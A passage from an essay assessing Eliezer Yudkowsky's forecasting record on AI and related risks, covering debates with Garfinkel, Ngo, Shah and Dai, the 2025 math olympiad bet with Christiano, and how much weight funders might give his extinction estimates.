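Yudkowsky has disowned most of what he wrote before 2003 and has published a long series of essays about his early mistakes. Disavowing a failed prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record, but it is good evidence about their future accuracy if they changed how they make predictions. Garfinkel thought the essays mostly explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about AI, and couldn't find one that applied lessons from the dates he got wrong to his later forecasts. A defender found a passage in which Yudkowsky says, roughly, that he hadn't yet learned about cognitive biases or giving probabilities.

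Richard Ngo, whose approach to combining worldviews was described in the previous section, thought Yudkowsky's early recognition of AI risk should count for much more than Garfinkel allowed. He argued that people with clean records have mostly avoided large claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry." Another reader compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb years before other physicists took it seriously but also predicted that the Nazis would win the war.

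Garfinkel replied that being early is different from being accurate. Suppose someone had forecast a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years, and everyone else then moved towards that forecast, from 1% to 5%, after Russia invaded Ukraine. If the true chance is 5%, the 50% forecast has an expected Brier penalty 0.2025 above the lowest possible, compared with 0.0016 for the 1% forecast. The warning may still have been the most useful thing anyone said that year, because it got people to look at the risk.

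Yudkowsky may not deserve all the credit for being early, either. A reader found a 1998 mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Bostrom's point became a central idea in the case for AI risk.

Ngo also saw the wider community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years as strong evidence for Yudkowsky. It would be strong evidence if events or their own study had convinced people. But if many moved out of respect for Yudkowsky, counting their agreement in his favour counts his opinion twice. The same problem came up when a reader suggested that Nate Soares, who led MIRI and held similar views, was a second source. Someone replied that a person who disagreed would hardly have become MIRI's director.

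Yudkowsky's defenders also wanted equal scrutiny for everyone else. One was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement on whose forum the argument took place. This is a fair objection to any comparison based on Garfinkel's list, because weights are relative, and nobody had searched the old writings of Yudkowsky's rivals in the same way. (Garfinkel made no claims about his own record.)

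A stranger objection was that we shouldn't count our survival against someone who predicted extinction, since nobody would be around to notice if the prediction had come true. A reader answered with the example of a friend who is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If you agreed at first, ten minutes without an explosion should lower your confidence that it is a bomb to about 9%. So our survival does count against the prediction. But a prediction of extinction can only hurt a forecaster's public record, which makes it more important to score their predictions about what happens before then.

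### Discount the person or correct the probability?

Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident. His remedy was to correct the probabilities and then give the corrected worldview substantial weight, whereas Garfinkel would give Yudkowsky no more weight than other researchers in the field. Ngo illustrated his approach with a project that is worthwhile only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and everybody else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it a weight of 0.3 produces

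0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

which is about twice the 10% a funder would use if it ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely changes a decision about grants in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought this was the wrong way to value a project. By the same method, if one person gave a 70% chance that a deworming charity's supporters are right and another gave 50%, their estimates of its value could differ by at most a factor of 1.4. In practice, people's estimates of how much good an action would do can easily differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

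Shah's main example was biosecurity. Preventing an engineered pandemic from killing everyone matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. That work would matter in one future in 10,000 if the chance of AI catastrophe is 99.99%, but in one in 20 if the chance is 95%. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, but others guessed that Yudkowsky's overall estimate was nearer 95%, and that the 99.99% figure left out the possibility of things going better than he expected.

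But the difference nearly disappears for a funder who takes a weighted average of people's probabilities. Suppose everyone else puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, roughly Garfinkel's estimate in 2022.

| How the funder treats Yudkowsky | Pooled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 99.99%, with a weight of 0.2 | 24% |
| 95%, with a weight of 0.2 | 23% |
| 95% corrected to 76%, with a weight of 0.2 | 19% |
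| 95%, with a weight of 0.05 | 9.5% |

The third row uses the correction that fitted Tetlock's political experts, because nobody has measured Yudkowsky's own overconfidence. In this example the weight matters much more than the correction, so a funder who needs a probability has to answer Garfinkel's question. Ngo's view seems more useful to a researcher deciding which ideas to investigate, since an idea may be worth a month's work whether the probability is 10% or 45%.

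Ngo added that Yudkowsky may be publishing his independent impressions, while more cautious people publish their adjusted views. He would then look less well calibrated even if his own evidence was as good as theirs.

Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that the quality of someone's past advice would be the best guide if people could measure it. Shah gave three possible guides rough scores out of ten.

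| What to judge an adviser by | Ease of judging it | Link with useful future advice |
|---|---|---|
| How reasonable their beliefs look | 5 | 3 |
| How coherent their worldview is | 3 | 2 |
| What their past advice achieved | 1 | 7 |

Ngo gave coherence a 5 in the last column. He also thought Yudkowsky's past advice was fairly easy to judge, because its main effect was to get people to start technical safety research much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good, but wasn't sure how much of it would have happened anyway. Bostrom, for example, might still have written his influential book. Some AI researchers also dismissed the subject because Yudkowsky had put them off, and his forceful style may have led people to work on the wrong problems.

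### Dai's five errors

Three years later, Wei Dai criticised Yudkowsky's strategy directly. The occasion was Benson-Tilsen's remark in *The problem of graceful deference* that Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had:

- aimed to win by building safe AI, without enough concern that this would inspire others to build AI too;
- believed that a small team could win that race while also solving the safety problems;
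- expected progress to be too fast for such hard problems, including ones he worked on himself, such as decision theory;
- encouraged excessive deference by writing so confidently and not explicitly discouraging it;
- concentrated on AI taking over because of wrong goals, and neglected other risks.

Dai said these had seemed like obvious mistakes at the time, and that he had argued against them in posts and comments. If those posts support his account, they are better evidence than a list written afterwards, because hindsight can't have shaped them. An assessor could have them coded blind, like Yudkowsky's essays.

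Benson-Tilsen answered that Yudkowsky "still probably wins", because he had worked intensely on the problem for over twenty years and had written much of the field's background. Benson-Tilsen thought Dai was comparing Yudkowsky with an ideal strategist, when the fair comparison was with a world where nobody had done that work. He also said that Yudkowsky, through the community he created, had done more than anyone else to improve the chances of persuading people not to build dangerous AI. He had meant to argue that deferring had gone badly even when people deferred to the best strategist they had, not to recommend deference.

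So the two may disagree less than they seemed to, because the best strategist in a small field can still make serious mistakes, and people can follow him too closely. The two do disagree about whether Yudkowsky's skill at explaining the strategic background shows that he is good at choosing a direction. Dai doubts it because choosing a direction requires thinking of every crucial consideration and weighing them all sensibly, and someone can explain the background well without doing either.

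Another commenter wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's writing had helped at all, since one of its main effects may have been to draw talented young people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted this in 2006 or 2010. The commenter admitted they hadn't either, but still thought it was a strategic error. The commenter is right when it comes to judging the results, but whether a sensible person could have foreseen the problem matters more when deciding whether to trust somebody's next piece of advice.

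### The mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky has also made one recent forecast with a number, a deadline and a named opponent. In November 2021 he and Christiano argued about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Christiano put the chance of this happening by the 2025 contest at 8%, and Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

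Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky offered several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly collect on that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. They also looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

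In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. A market on the prediction site Manifold was set to resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged a success, and it did so after Christiano confirmed the result.

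| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Specialists in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All four thought an AI was unlikely to win gold, so none scored well. The result still favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1, and over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1. If no AI had won gold, that would have favoured Christiano over Yudkowsky by only 1.1 to 1.

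Christiano first suggested that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. After a reader objected that this was far too much, he withdrew the suggestion and agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question. But he had also written down how a gold medal would change his own views, committing himself before the result more clearly than most strategists do. It would raise his estimated chance of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden jump in AI's abilities from 30% to perhaps 50%.

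Luck also affected the result. Before the contest, the research group Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that medals are a "fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do. Its later *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved by then. With one more hard problem in the contest, Christiano would probably have won.

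Christiano had separately put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. The models failed to solve it in 2025, so that forecast seems to have held up. Yudkowsky gave no probability for it.

### Later judgements of the field's strategy

Benson-Tilsen complained that the field neglected persuasion. Ngo has since made a harsher complaint. He argues that people who set out to advance safety research faster than AI's abilities ended up advancing the abilities much more. Some who replied thought this showed only that improving AI is easier than making it safe. Anyone who announces that advanced AI will be enormously important will also inspire some people to build it, and the critics haven't shown that a different plan would have done better.

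Dai pointed out in that discussion that MIRI had itself planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo answered that the plan could at least fail harmlessly, because MIRI meant to solve the theory before building anything. Dai has also said that he may not have argued hard enough against some of Yudkowsky's early influence on the field because he benefited from it, as it made his own interest in decision theory seem central to AI safety. Yudkowsky, the best-known supporter of MIRI's original plan, has also moved away from it and now works on getting people to stop building self-improving AI.

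People credit the field most for taking the danger seriously early. Researchers once saw AI risk as a fringe subject, and it now attracts leading academics. Even here, it is unclear how much the field contributed, because the academics might have come anyway once AI became powerful.

### Sorting the record

| Claim | Type | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World-changing nanotechnology by 2010 | Resolved forecast | Wrong |
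| Nanotechnology would probably destroy us unless superintelligent AI came first | Conditional forecast | Void |
| His team would build an AI surpassing humans by 2020 | Resolved forecast | Wrong |
| At least a 16% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Resolved forecast | It happened |
| Advanced AI won't need much computing power | Open forecast | Doing badly |
| One team will suddenly pull far ahead | Open forecast | Disputed |
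| Misaligned AI will almost certainly kill everyone | Open forecast | Can be scored only if it's wrong |
| His writing made the world safer | Counterfactual claim | Disputed, though many critics agree |
| Aiming to build safe AI encouraged a race | Counterfactual claim | Disputed |
| The field should have put more into persuasion | Counterfactual claim | Yudkowsky now favours persuasion |

The table has only three resolved forecasts. The two misses are over twenty years old and probably share a cause, and the olympiad forecast was a better guess than its rivals about a single event. Separating two forecasters of clearly different skill could take 165 independent questions, according to the earlier estimate, so nobody can rank Yudkowsky against his colleagues on this evidence.

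Yudkowsky's record still supports giving his views a lot of weight on which dangers and arguments deserve attention. He took up an important problem when hardly anyone else had, and even Garfinkel recommends reading him. A newcomer can study the problems he raises and make up their own mind about the answers.

Yudkowsky's record supports giving his forecasts of when a technology will arrive about as much weight as those of any other well-informed person. His early wrong forecasts suggest that he expects technologies too soon, but they are too old and too few to justify a precise correction.

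On the probability of extinction, the record gives no reason for a larger share than other established researchers get. Among ten researchers with equal weights, a Yudkowsky who says 95% and nine others who say 5% produce a pooled estimate of 14%. Giving him a weight of 0.3 instead would produce 32%, and nothing in the resolved forecasts could justify that increase. This is Garfinkel's conclusion, but it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky having a worse record than the others, because nobody has scored theirs. (Garfinkel also warns that people who choose to study AI risk may be more worried than the evidence justifies, so the other nine could be too high as well.)

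Most of the claims about the field's direction depend on what would have happened if people had chosen differently, so the record supports giving only modest weight to Yudkowsky or his critics on that question. Dai argues that explaining a problem and choosing a plan are different skills, which is a good reason not to give Yudkowsky's plans the same high weight as his arguments. A funder considering one of his current proposals should ask how it is supposed to work and what he expects to see in the next two years if he is right.
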